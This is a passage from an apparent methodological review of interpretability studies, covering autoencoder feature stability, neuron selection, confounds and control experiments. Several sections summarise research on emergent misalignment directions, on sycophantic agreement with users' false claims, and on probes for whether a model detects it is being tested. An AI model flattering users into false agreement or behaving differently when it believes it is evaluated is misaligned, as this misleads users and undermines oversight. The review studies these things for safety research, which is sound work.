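The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and many respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tro". Removing stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

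Even so, the main directions that one autoencoder's unstable features span also account well for the unstable features of the others. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders represent a shared region of the hidden state using different axes.

Suppose, in four dimensions, that one autoencoder's features point along the coordinate axes and another's are (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Any feature from the first has a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with any feature from the second, so none of them recurs under the 0.7 rule, even though both sets span the same space.

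Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every autoencoder, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Crowding into a small subspace is therefore enough to make features unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

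A shared subspace is also a much weaker finding than a shared direction, because two runs could share the whole subspace and still link a behaviour to unrelated directions within it. In a subspace of 400 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.05. Some agreement between seeds is also inevitable when the subspace is this large. The unstable features have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they fill) of 59% to 65% of the hidden state's width, and a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would contain, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length.

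The study's best evidence that recurrence is meaningful comes from a control experiment. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well. A feature with a convincing description may therefore not recur in another autoencoder.

If researchers compare adapters using a different autoencoder for each one, a difference between the autoencoders could look like a difference between the adapters. They can avoid this by using the same autoencoder for every adapter. Neurons don't have this problem, because the frozen base model keeps their axes the same across adapters.

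### A direction that works in other fine-tunes

The experiments with new prompts and new autoencoders did not change the language model, but research on emergent misalignment has compared different fine-tunes. According to Haseeb and Tahir's summary, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) found similar misalignment directions in independently fine-tuned models, and interventions based on these directions suppressed misaligned behaviour across models. This is effect transfer for a direction, between fine-tunes that differed in more than their seeds.

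A misalignment direction is typically the average hidden state over misaligned answers minus the average over aligned ones, so it contains the neuron-wise mean difference for every coordinate of a layer. Researchers who use the whole vector don't have to select neurons, so two runs can't look different just because nearly tied neurons were selected in one and not the other.

Haseeb and Tahir computed such directions for their medical, financial and sports models from 50 pairs of answers. Adding each model's own direction at layer 23 raised the number of misaligned answers from 12 to 17 of 20 in the medical model, from 7 to 10 of 20 in the financial model, and from 30 to 48 of 80 in the sports model. They did not report adding one model's direction to another model.

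In their setup, similar directions could also arise without similar fine-tuning. All three models read the same answers, which the medical model had written. Since the models share a base, they would probably represent the difference between harmful and harmless text in similar ways even if their adapters had learned nothing in common. Researchers can check this by computing the direction in the base model from the same answers. If that direction suppresses misalignment equally well, the fine-tuned models are probably using a direction that existed before fine-tuning.

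*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust emergent misalignment is. The researchers alternated between harmful and harmless financial advice while training adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Just 40 harmless examples seemed to undo the misalignment, and further harmful training didn't bring it back. But the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, harmful training could misalign the model again.

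Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found one at around step 200, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour. This mismatch doesn't contradict the transfer result, because it concerns adapter weights, not activations. In the brain-encoding study, adapters with nearly orthogonal weights had very similar effects on the hidden state. The problem with answer length is more relevant to the transfer result, because a mean difference between two groups of answers will include whatever else distinguishes them, such as length or style.

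Misalignment also spreads unevenly, which one might not expect if a single direction controlled all of it. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) built 12 datasets by combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). When they trained on one combination, misalignment spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts on the same subject.

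Some prompts also allow harmful answers more readily than others. That could explain why some tasks produce more misaligned answers overall, but not why misalignment is usually highest when the training and test tasks match. However, training on harmless data from almost any of the 12 combinations restored alignment, which is consistent with a shared component. Askin and colleagues measured behaviour and didn't compare directions. Their results are compatible with a common direction plus something specific to each task.

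*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) is a benchmark covering eight models and 13 harmful datasets. For 12 of the datasets, it also trains a control adapter on the same prompts with harmless answers. Comparing directions from the harmful and harmless adapters would remove much of what comes from the subject and format. However, the benchmark uses one seed per fine-tune. The paper argues that training randomness can't cause the difference between paired adapters because they share a seed, but the size of that difference could still change under another seed.

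### Shared heads, separate directions

Conversely, the same components can recur while the directions differ. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied attention heads in 12 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One set of prompts tested whether the model agreed with a user's false claim, another contrasted true and false statements, and a third concerned opinions on contested questions with no correct answer.

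Pandey scores each head by how much its output to the hidden state changes between a task's two conditions. The top heads for agreement with false claims and for false statements overlapped by 40% to 87%, and the two directions had cosines between 0.43 and 0.81. Opinion prompts also involved many of the same heads in the five models tested, but the direction for opinions was nearly orthogonal to the one for factual errors, with an absolute cosine below 0.14.

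These findings are compatible because the score ignores direction. If a head's output changes by (3, 0) on one task and by (0, 3) on another, it scores 3 on both, even though the changes are orthogonal. A head can write many such directions, but a single coordinate can only go up or down, so separating tasks this way requires several neurons.

The overlap for opinions is 51 to 1,755 times what chance would give, but these ratios make it seem larger than it is. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and Pandey takes the top 15 for each task. Three random lists of 15 would share an average of 15³/208², or about 0.08 heads, so four shared heads are enough for a ratio of 51.

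Interventions also affect the tasks differently. Zeroing the heads that false claims and false statements share in Gemma-2-2B raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, but barely changed accuracy on factual statements (69% to 70%). On opinions, it had small effects in different directions. A list of shared heads alone would have misleadingly suggested that opinions use the same mechanism as the other two tasks.

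Haseeb and Tahir's transplants between fine-tunes are more informative than their list of recurring heads, because the transplants could work only if the heads carried similar content in both fine-tunes.

Pandey also trained adapters to reduce sycophancy. Agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in a Mistral model and from 52% to 28% in a Gemma model. A probe trained on sycophancy still detected false statements about as well as before, with an AUROC within 0.05 of its earlier value. The signals for sycophancy and false statements therefore stayed related even though the behaviour changed. Pandey compared the signals within each model, so the result doesn't show whether a direction from the original model would still steer the trained one.

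### Which level each result supports

| Study | What changed | What recurred |
|---|---|---|
| Saadatinia and colleagues | Prompts | The combined vector, more than the connections or features, but less reliably for sycophancy |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | The autoencoder's seed | About half of the features, and the subspace that the unstable ones span |
| Soligo and colleagues | The fine-tune | A direction and its effect on behaviour |
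| Haseeb and Tahir | The fine-tuning data | Three attention heads, with partly interchangeable outputs |
| Pandey | The task | Many heads, but the direction only where the tasks involve factual errors |

None of these studies retrained an adapter with only the seed changed and then compared directions. The memorisation study did change the seed in its retraining test, but the result is best read as evidence about a vector, because Huang and colleagues shifted thousands of coordinates together. The test shows that this particular combined shift still works in a second adapter. It doesn't show that any one of those coordinates is necessary. Other coordinates might work as well, just as separate sets of weight rows can produce the same refusal.

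The researchers could test this by shifting the next 5% of coordinates in the ranking by their own mean differences, scaled to match the combined size of the original shift in each layer. If this steers the retrained adapter about as well as the original list does, that list is only one sample from a broader direction. If the effect largely disappears, the particular neurons on the list matter.

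## How can a dataset make a model look modular when it is not?

The memorisation study's evidence depends on a few synthetic datasets, whether it found particular neurons or a broader direction. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation and generalisation have "separable neural pathways" and that their models are modular, which is a stronger claim than that some neurons can steer the model. Retraining an adapter can't properly test the claim of modularity, because the data stay the same.

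### What a modular model would have to do

A model is functionally modular for behaviours A and B if disabling one set of neurons harms A but not B, and disabling another set harms B but not A. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses it to define modularity in artificial networks.

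Researchers need to find a separate set of neurons for each behaviour because one behaviour may simply be easier to break. If disabling a set of neurons in LLaMA eliminates most memorised answers and leaves worked-out answers intact, those neurons may form a memorisation module, or memorised answers may be so fragile that almost any disturbance destroys them. If disabling a second set harms only the worked-out answers, fragility isn't the whole explanation.

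The ablations in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* come close to this standard. Ablating neurons found on language tasks barely affected other tasks. Ablating neurons found on reasoning tasks reduced accuracy on language tasks by only 0.38%, but reduced it within their own domains by 7.9% to 32.0%. The evidence for a separate social-reasoning module is weaker, since the differences for that module weren't statistically significant.

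These ablations replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on an altered question that has a different correct answer, which pushes the model toward a wrong answer as well as disabling the neuron. Using average activity instead in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct reduced the loss within language from 19.6% to 6.2%. That was still about ten times the loss on other tasks, so the push toward a wrong answer affects the size of the dissociation but isn't needed to produce it.

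Huang and colleagues don't run a test of this kind. They shift the activity of a single list of neurons, in one direction for generalisation and in the other for memorisation. Even a single neuron could produce both effects if high activity favoured one answer and low activity favoured the other. The steering results are therefore compatible with two modules but don't require them.

### Why different activity is not enough

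When a model gives two different answers, its activity must differ somewhere, because identical activity would produce identical output. That difference could come from separate mechanisms or from small changes within one mechanism.

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found an example of small changes within one mechanism. They trained small models from scratch to add four-digit numbers and replaced 5% of the training answers with random wrong numbers. One hidden unit responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. On 3536 + 4028, the unit's activity was 2.07 early in training, when the model gave the correct sum, 7564, and 0.18 after the model had memorised the wrong answer, 6108.

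This unit still responded to the same ranges of sums as before, and training had only suppressed it for the memorised exception, yet by mean difference it would look like a generalisation neuron. Du and colleagues also found that the components used for memorising overlapped heavily with those used for generalising. In a second task, with questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", they removed the model's internal signal for the mentor. This harmed worked-out answers more, but it also harmed memorised ones, which the model could in principle have recalled without identifying the mentor.

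Activity can also mislead in the opposite direction. Saha and colleagues trained recurrent networks on 11 cognitive tasks and compared two of the tasks, using a score that is 0 when there is no double dissociation. In networks with the tanh activation function, 30% of units seemed from their activity to be specialised for one of the two tasks, but disabling those units gave a score of 0.00. Disabling learned subspaces, which combine many units, gave 0.37 or 0.47, depending on how freely the researchers could transform the activity. They trained the subspaces to separate the tasks, which gives more freedom than choosing individual units, but ablation on new data still showed the dissociation. For language models, they report only which sentences lie close together in each subspace, which is weaker evidence.

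Whether a model looks modular also depends on the measure. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared grammatical tasks with tasks that need reasoning or knowledge. The circuits for the two groups were not dissociated when measured by overlap, but a division seemed more plausible when the researchers tested how well each circuit could perform the other tasks.

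### Markers and numbers in the addition task

In the addition task, each memorised answer is a marker made of random characters, while each worked-out answer is a number. Huang and colleagues record activity at the end of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer. A neuron that prepares the model to write a marker would be more active before memorised answers, so it would score as a memorisation neuron. But it might have no role in recall, and might be just as active if the model were copying a marker from the prompt.

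Such neurons are plausible. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons associated with predicting a particular next token and describes them as likely to behave more consistently across contexts than most neurons. A neuron like this in the frozen base model could easily keep working when the adapter is retrained.

The layer-by-layer results fit this explanation. Both the mean differences and the accuracy of classifiers trained to tell the behaviours apart rise in the later layers. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that later layers contain more information about the behaviour. But later layers also determine the next token, so information about the type of output should increase there too.

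Real memorisation could also produce a late rise, though, so the rise is not evidence for either explanation. In Du and colleagues' addition model, the correct and memorised answers are both numbers. When they read a prediction from the third of the model's four layers, it matched the first digit of the correct sum about 50% of the time and the first digit of the memorised answer about 10% of the time. At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

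The output type is a possible confound in the addition results, but nobody has shown that it produced them. It can't explain the inference results, because both answers there are colours. Each of the 26 names goes with five of the 24 colours, so an average colour is the memorised answer for about five names and can be the correct answer for the others. A neuron that promotes the word "red" would therefore not be consistently linked to either behaviour. The selected neurons still steered the inference model towards memorisation far better than random neurons did.

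In the inference task, the worked-out colour always appears in the prompt but the memorised colour often doesn't, so a neuron that helps copy words from the prompt would score as a generalisation neuron. That neuron would have little to do with generalising in arithmetic, even if copying the right colour is arguably part of generalising in this task.

In the swap between tasks, the addition neurons steered the inference model in no clear direction. This fits the idea that they mainly prepare a marker, since the inference model answers with colours, but it would also happen if they stored associations with particular number pairs.

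Huang and colleagues guard against confounds mainly by using paired prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same four numbers, including the same memorised pair in the same position, which rules out many explanations based on the input, such as a neuron that recognises one of the memorised pairs. The pairing doesn't control the output, because the researchers keep a prompt pair only if the model answers one prompt with a marker and the other with a number. Behaviour and output type therefore always change together within these prompt pairs.

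### Crossing behaviour with output type

Suppose a neuron's activity rises by 0.2 when the model memorises and by 1.0 when it is about to write a marker. In the existing data, the neuron's activity is 1.2 before memorised answers and 0 before worked-out ones, so the mean difference is 1.2. No analysis of these two activity values can separate the 0.2 due to memorising from the 1.0 due to the marker, because the data contains no memorised numbers or worked-out markers.

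A crossed design adds the missing combinations.

| | Answer is a marker | Answer is a number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Worked out | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

In the crossed data, with equal numbers of prompts in the four groups, the first neuron's mean difference between the behaviours is 0.2, compared with 1.2 in the confounded data. This can change which neurons the researchers select. A second neuron that rises by 0.6 for memorisation, regardless of output type, would rank below the first in the confounded data but above it in the crossed data.

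Partial mixing helps only a little. If 90% of memorised answers and 10% of worked-out answers were markers, the first neuron's difference would still be 0.2 + 1.0 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 1.0. Researchers can avoid this by comparing memorised and worked-out answers within each output type. They should report both comparisons, not just the average, because a neuron with differences of 0.4 for markers and 0 for numbers would also average 0.2, although it responds only to memorised markers.

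To build the design, Huang and colleagues could give half of their ten number pairs a fixed wrong number instead of a marker, as Du and colleagues do. For the remaining group, they could train the model to turn some sums into markers by a fixed rule whenever the prompt contains a particular symbol. That symbol would have to appear equally often with memorised answers, or it would become a new confound. The first change alone would let them compare memorised numbers with worked-out numbers, which would remove most of the problem.

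*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how large such an effect can be. Other researchers had trained probes to detect whether a model "knows" it is being tested, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and ordinary chat messages as examples of real use, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format. Devbunova trained a probe this way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with prompts matched for length, then had another model rewrite chat messages in benchmark format. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten messages as tests. Rewriting chat messages in a formal tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

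After training on all four combinations of context and format, the probe made this mistake on only 7.2% of the rewritten messages. Devbunova concludes that it had learned the underlying context. However, the new prompts used to evaluate the probe came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and the informal "tests" were only the opening turns of dialogues from a reasoning benchmark. The probe classified all of these as tests, although little in an opening turn shows that it comes from a test. The probe may have learned to recognise the datasets, which the crossed design did not control for.

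*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) applies the idea to whether an answer is correct and whether the model judges it to be correct. These usually match, so the paper averages activity within each of the four combinations and estimates each factor's association with activity separately.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) separates the response to a word from the response to its grammatical role in code. For the Python keyword "for", one set of prompts contains real loops, and another contains the word in places such as comments, names or list comprehensions. Subtracting the second set's average activity removes the response to the word itself. Wilam also matches the surrounding code between the sets, but the matching fails for compound statements, so their scores may partly reflect the surrounding code.

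The modularity result for language and reasoning controls for output differently, by comparing two versions of a question that usually have the same kind of answer, such as 101 and 102, or "is" and "are". This should cancel out neurons that only prepare the model to output a number or a verb. But the kind of answer still varies between domains, so neurons that help select which number to output could recur across arithmetic tasks and be absent from grammar tasks.

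The paper's controls don't directly address this. The same analysis showed no comparable separation between the reasoning domains in GPT-2, which fails most of the reasoning tasks, so the prompts alone don't create the pattern. But GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both versions of a question, so the analysis would also miss neurons that affect which answer ranks higher. Another control accounts for similarity between prompts but not between answers. Better evidence is that arithmetic tasks share neurons whether the problems and answers are written in digits or words, and that physical and social reasoning use mostly different neurons even though many of the answers in both are single descriptive words.

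### Keeping only prompts near the tipping point

The pairs also come from prompts on which the model is nearly undecided, and this can change which neurons score highly.

Suppose the model gives the memorised answer whenever m + n is above 0. The value m is how strongly the prompt evokes that answer, and it is spread evenly from −10 to 10 across prompts. The value n is the small effect of which of the first two numbers comes first, and it is either +1 or −1. Swapping the two numbers reverses the sign of n and leaves m unchanged, so the answer changes only if m is between −1 and 1, which is true of 10% of prompts.

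| Mean difference between memorised and worked-out answers | All prompts | Pairs that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron whose activity equals m | 9.9 | 0 |
| Neuron whose activity equals n | 0.2 | 2.0 |

Across all prompts, the first neuron almost completely determines the answer. In the selected pairs, both prompts have the same m, so the difference between their answers comes from the neuron for number order instead. The model in this example only adds two signals and compares the total with a threshold, so neither neuron is part of a module.

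Steering might not reveal the problem, because neuron n does affect the answer and a large enough shift in it would change the answer on any prompt. Huang and colleagues do not report how close their steering prompts were to the point where the answer changes, so it is hard to know whether the selected neurons normally determine the answer or can do so only when steered.

The researchers could repeat the scoring on prompts that the model answers confidently. However, prompts that reliably produce memorisation will differ from those that reliably produce generalisation in more than the order of their numbers. Finding the same neurons both ways would still be good evidence, because the two analyses have different weaknesses.

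Other studies also filter their questions, some in a similar way and some in the opposite way. The correctness-probe study samples eight answers per question and keeps questions with at least one correct and one incorrect answer, which favours questions the model is unsure about. The language and reasoning study keeps a question only if the model answers both versions correctly, which favours easy questions. If two studies disagree about which neurons matter for a skill, a difference in selection like this could be the reason.

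### Stopping training at a chosen mix

Huang and colleagues also chose when to study the model. They stopped training on the inference task when 28% of test answers were memorised and 55% were worked out, and on the addition task when 62% were memorised and 38% were worked out. A model may show such a mixture only briefly.

Du and colleagues' addition model first learned the general rule. By step 4,000 it gave the correct sum for nearly all the training examples with wrong labels, although it had never seen those sums as answers. After step 5,000 it began giving the memorised wrong answers instead, and by the end of training it did so almost every time. A researcher who stopped training partway would have found both behaviours on the same kind of prompt.

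A model that gives the correct sum on some prompts and a memorised answer on others can look as if it is switching between two modules when it is only partway through learning the memorised answers. Suppose the signal for the correct sum has a constant strength of 5, while the signal for the memorised answer grows from 0 to 10 during training and varies slightly between prompts. If the stronger signal determines the answer, the model always gives the sum early in training and always gives the memorised answer late in training. When the second signal is near 5, it gives a mix of the two. The model computes both signals on every prompt throughout training, and only their relative strength changes.

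Du and colleagues tested a similar idea by looking for the correct sum in models' hidden states on examples where the models had memorised a wrong answer. The sum should be absent if a model switches to a separate mechanism when it memorises, but they could often still detect it in the middle layers, even after the model had memorised the wrong answers almost perfectly. Their models were small and trained from scratch, so an adapter on a pretrained LLaMA may behave differently.

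Retraining doesn't help if the new run stops at the same mix, because the researchers will measure the second adapter in the same temporary state. A better check is to follow one run past the original stopping point and score the neurons at several mixes, for example when 20%, 50% and 80% of answers are memorised. Neurons with a lasting role should stay near the top of the ranking. With a fixed set of prompts, the researchers could also see whether the neurons change before the answers do.

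### Neurons whose meaning depends on the dataset

The problem of dataset-dependent neurons predates LoRA. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the meaning of neurons in BERT, an early language model, by reading the sentences that activated each one most strongly. As in the memorisation study, they defined a neuron as a coordinate of a layer's output.

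In a dataset of questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the model's last layer responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. In the same model, the neuron's top examples from Wikipedia were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event, and its top examples from a collection of novels described people taking something out of a bag or pocket.

Across four datasets, 25 neurons showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. In the sets of sentences that activated a neuron most, at least one pattern was clear to both annotators 80% of the time, compared with 14% for random sets. But the top sentences for random directions in the hidden state had clear patterns about as often (82%), so a convincing pattern is not evidence that the neuron is a special unit.

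Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's hidden-state space. A dataset's most extreme sentences in any direction come from the edge of its region, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar. They recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. The study examined only a few neurons, and its annotators knew which dataset they were reading, but neuron 221 is hard to explain as annotator error.

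The same could happen with mean differences. A neuron that separates memorised from worked-out sums might separate something else in ordinary text, and we couldn't tell from the addition data. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that neurons tied to one next token may avoid the illusion, partly because its prompts come from several kinds of text. Such neurons would then be easier to interpret, but they are also the ones that could confound the addition task.

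Wilam measures this dependence for code. The method records each generated prompt's features, such as its length and how deeply the code is nested, so it can recalculate a neuron's score for a different mixture of features without rerunning the model. Changing the mixture moved the scores for a typical construct 2.34 times as far as drawing new prompts from the original mixture did. A neuron's score can therefore be repeatable for one dataset and still change noticeably with another.

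### What control tasks can and cannot detect

A separate concern with Huang and colleagues' classifiers is that a sufficiently flexible classifier might learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking whether a probe can also learn random labels. For a part-of-speech probe, researchers assign each word a random label and use it for every occurrence of that word. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe could otherwise score well by learning that "walk" is a verb, without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

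Hewitt and Liang measure a probe's selectivity, which here means

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Low selectivity suggests that the probe could have learned the task by itself. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than multi-layer probes with similar accuracy.

The memorisation study used classifiers with two hidden layers, each twice as wide as the hidden state. For LLaMA, each classifier had about 57 million weights and was trained on at most 26,000 hidden states. Accuracy on held-out prompts shows that the classifiers did more than memorise individual examples. But Huang and colleagues report no control task, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy comes from information that is easy to read from the hidden states and how much from the classifiers' flexibility.

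Later work questioned how control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" always has the same label in the control task, though it can be a noun or a verb in real text. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it a poor match for the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that had seemed highly selective in other tests reached 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. The paper concludes that even when labels are random, high control accuracy may not come from the probe alone.

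A control task also can't detect the output confound. Suppose a classifier predicts memorisation with 95% accuracy and random labels with 55%. Its selectivity is 40 points, but it could have achieved this just by detecting that the model is about to write a marker. Selectivity can therefore be high when the hidden states encode only something that always accompanies the target property. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that they genuinely encode the property itself.

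A newer kind of control can remove a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only their position. One control shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the paper's main analysis detect more than position, since they did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

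The equivalent for the addition task would be to shuffle the behaviour labels among answers of the same type. The existing data doesn't allow this because every marker is memorised and every number is worked out, so answers of the same type all have the same label.

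## Which controls separate a real effect from chance?

Suppose researchers select the top 1% of LLaMA 3.2-3B's 86,016 coordinates in one adapter, which gives 860 neurons. They shift these neurons in a retrained adapter, and 60% of the answers switch to the intended behaviour. Shifting any other 860 neurons might have done the same, and so might any shift of that size in the same layers. A control tests one of these explanations by repeating the experiment with one thing changed.

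| Control | What stays the same | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of random neurons | Number of neurons | Changing any 860 neurons would do this |
| Layer-matched random neurons | Number in each layer | Changing any neurons at those depths would do this |
| Magnitude-matched random neurons or direction | Size of the change | Any disturbance of that size would do this |
| Reversed sign | Neurons and sizes | The shift disturbs the model without pushing it in a direction |
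| Shuffled behaviour labels | Prompts, activity and selection method | The selection picked out noise |
| Another task's neurons | Selection method, number and size | The neurons matter for every task |
| The target adapter's own neurons | Adapter, prompts and method | A weak result means only that this adapter is hard to steer |
| Strength tuned on separate prompts | Everything except the prompts used for tuning | The success rate is the luckiest of many attempts |

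### Equal numbers from the same layers

Removing random neurons shows how much damage to expect from removing that many neurons of any kind. The number of neurons also matters in training experiments, so Leng and Xiong fixed it in one of their comparisons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports several stronger versions of this control for its keystone neurons. Removing random neurons from the same kinds of weight matrix did little, and removing those with the largest weights lowered performance without causing a complete collapse. The paper also removes increasing numbers of random neurons to find how many cause a similar collapse. This expresses the effect as a number of ordinary neurons, which is more informative than a single comparison.

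Many selected sets of neurons are no better than random ones. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026) studies three audio-language models that judge from recorded speech whether the speaker has a cognitive impairment. It ablates 24 selected sets, each with 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons in the model's decoder, and compares them with random sets of the same size from the same layers. Only seven passed this comparison on both main measures. The paper also compares its eight strongest sets with equally active neurons, because ablating a random neuron that is rarely active changes little.

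Random control neurons need to come from the same layers as the selected neurons because some layers are much more sensitive than others. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), priming a model with another language made its late layers more sensitive, and removing random units there also did more damage. Comparing the selected neurons with random neurons from the whole model would have made some of that damage look specific to the selected neurons.

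Even a layer-matched control can vary too much in the first layer to separate a real effect from chance. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) removed selected attention heads from several models and compared each selection with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. In Pythia, removing one selection, mostly from the first layer, reduced accuracy by 38 percentage points. Removing the random sets reduced it by 21.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 29.5 and a maximum of 73.

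In the paper's strongest result, the selected heads had 34 times the effect of random heads. The random heads' average effect was −0.5 points with a standard deviation of 5.1 over ten draws, so the standard error of that average is about 1.6. The true average could easily be zero, and dividing by a number that close to zero can give almost any ratio. The difference between the two effects is more useful, at about 17 points, or more than three times the standard deviation of the random sets.

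### How much overlap depth can produce

Depth also affects how many neurons two lists share by chance. Two lists of K neurons drawn at random from a pool of N share K²/N on average. For lists of 860 from a pool of 86,016, that is 8.6 neurons. If both lists lie in the last quarter of the layers, the pool shrinks to 21,504 and the average rises to 34.4.

| Where both lists lie | Coordinates in the pool | Expected number shared | Jaccard index |
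|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 layers | 86,016 | 8.6 | 0.005 |
| Last 14 layers | 43,008 | 17.2 | 0.010 |
| Last 7 layers | 21,504 | 34.4 | 0.020 |
| Last 2 layers | 6,144 | 120.4 | 0.075 |

An overlap of 34 is about nine standard deviations above 8.6, so it would be highly significant in a standard test even if the neurons in the two lists had nothing in common except their depth in the network. This could easily happen with the memorisation study's method, because Huang and colleagues found that their largest mean differences clustered towards the output end of the network.

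Real lists won't lie entirely in a few layers, so researchers should calculate the expected overlap layer by layer and add it up:

expected overlap = Σ (aₗ × bₗ / nₗ)

where aₗ and bₗ are the numbers of neurons that the two lists have in layer l, and nₗ is the number of neurons in that layer. If 80% of each list is spread over the last seven layers and the rest over the other 21, this gives about 22.5 shared neurons, or 2.6 times the figure for the whole model.

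A coordinate's values in neighbouring layers are also related, because each layer adds to the hidden state it receives. If coordinate 500 separates the two behaviours in layer 22, it probably does so in layer 23 too. If every selected coordinate appeared in all of the last seven layers, each list of 860 would contain only about 123 independent choices. The expected overlap would still be 34.4, but its standard deviation would rise from 5.6 to about 15. An overlap of 60 would then be only 1.7 standard deviations above chance, rather than the 4.6 given by the simple calculation.

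### Matching the size of the change

In steering experiments, a control also has to match the size of the shift. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) steers a Gemma model with three autoencoder features at once, each with a strength of 200. The three directions are almost orthogonal, so their sum has a length of 1.724 (close to √3), and the total shift has a length of about 345. The control therefore adds a random direction with a strength of 345, not 200. On a set of control prompts, the model's output degenerated 58.3% of the time with the three features and 1.7% with the random direction. The paper also checks that both shifts changed the length and direction of the hidden state by similar amounts.

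In the cognitive-impairment study, a similar control gave the opposite result. The study's steering vector, the difference between the average activity for the two diagnoses, changed the models' decisions smoothly as its strength increased. But after correction for multiple tests, it did no better than random directions of the same length. A smooth response to strength doesn't show that a direction is meaningful, because a random direction may produce one too. The paper therefore bases its claim of a selective effect on the ablations alone.

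When researchers shift individual neurons, they can define a control shift of "the same size" in several ways. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) tests neurons linked to a particular language by moving each one from its average activity in that language to its average in the others. As a control, it shifts random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts did about 1% as much damage as the language-neuron shifts. They also harmed the target language and the other languages equally (0.013 for both), while shifting the language neurons mostly harmed the target language.

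A shift of three standard deviations is 0.3 for a neuron with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 6 for one with a standard deviation of 2. If language neurons vary more than ordinary ones, the random shifts were smaller in absolute terms. The paper's half-strength test suggests that this isn't the main reason they did less damage. Halving the random shifts roughly halved their damage, from 0.013 to 0.006, so they might have to be about 100 times larger to do as much damage as shifting the language neurons. The paper treats the half-strength result as ruling out a dose–response relationship, but it looks like a very weak, proportional one. Testing larger random shifts would have been more direct.

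### Signs and labels

A reversed-sign control avoids most of these problems because it uses the same neurons and sizes. It would also show whether the shifts in the swap between addition and inference had a direction.

Researchers could also keep the same neurons and shift sizes but randomize the sign of each shift. With 860 shifts of equal size, the new set of shifts is almost orthogonal to the original, with a typical cosine of about 0.03. If it works as well as the original, the signs of the mean differences don't matter, and the intervention probably just disturbs some sensitive neurons.

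Shuffling the labels tests the selection of neurons rather than the steering. When researchers rank 86,016 neurons, some will correlate with the behaviour by chance. With 100 prompts of each kind, an unrelated neuron's correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.07, and if the neurons varied independently, the largest of 86,016 such correlations would be about 0.3. Ranking all the neurons again with shuffled labels shows how large the top correlations get by chance in the actual data, where neurons don't vary independently.

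Chance correlations were probably not a serious problem in the memorisation study, because with its 13,000 pairs for inference the largest would be only about 0.03. The risk is greater for methods that select neurons from a handful of questions. For paired prompts, researchers should shuffle the labels by swapping them within randomly chosen pairs, which preserves the pairing. If they steer with neurons selected from the shuffled data, they need to enlarge the shifts, because the mean differences will be close to zero.

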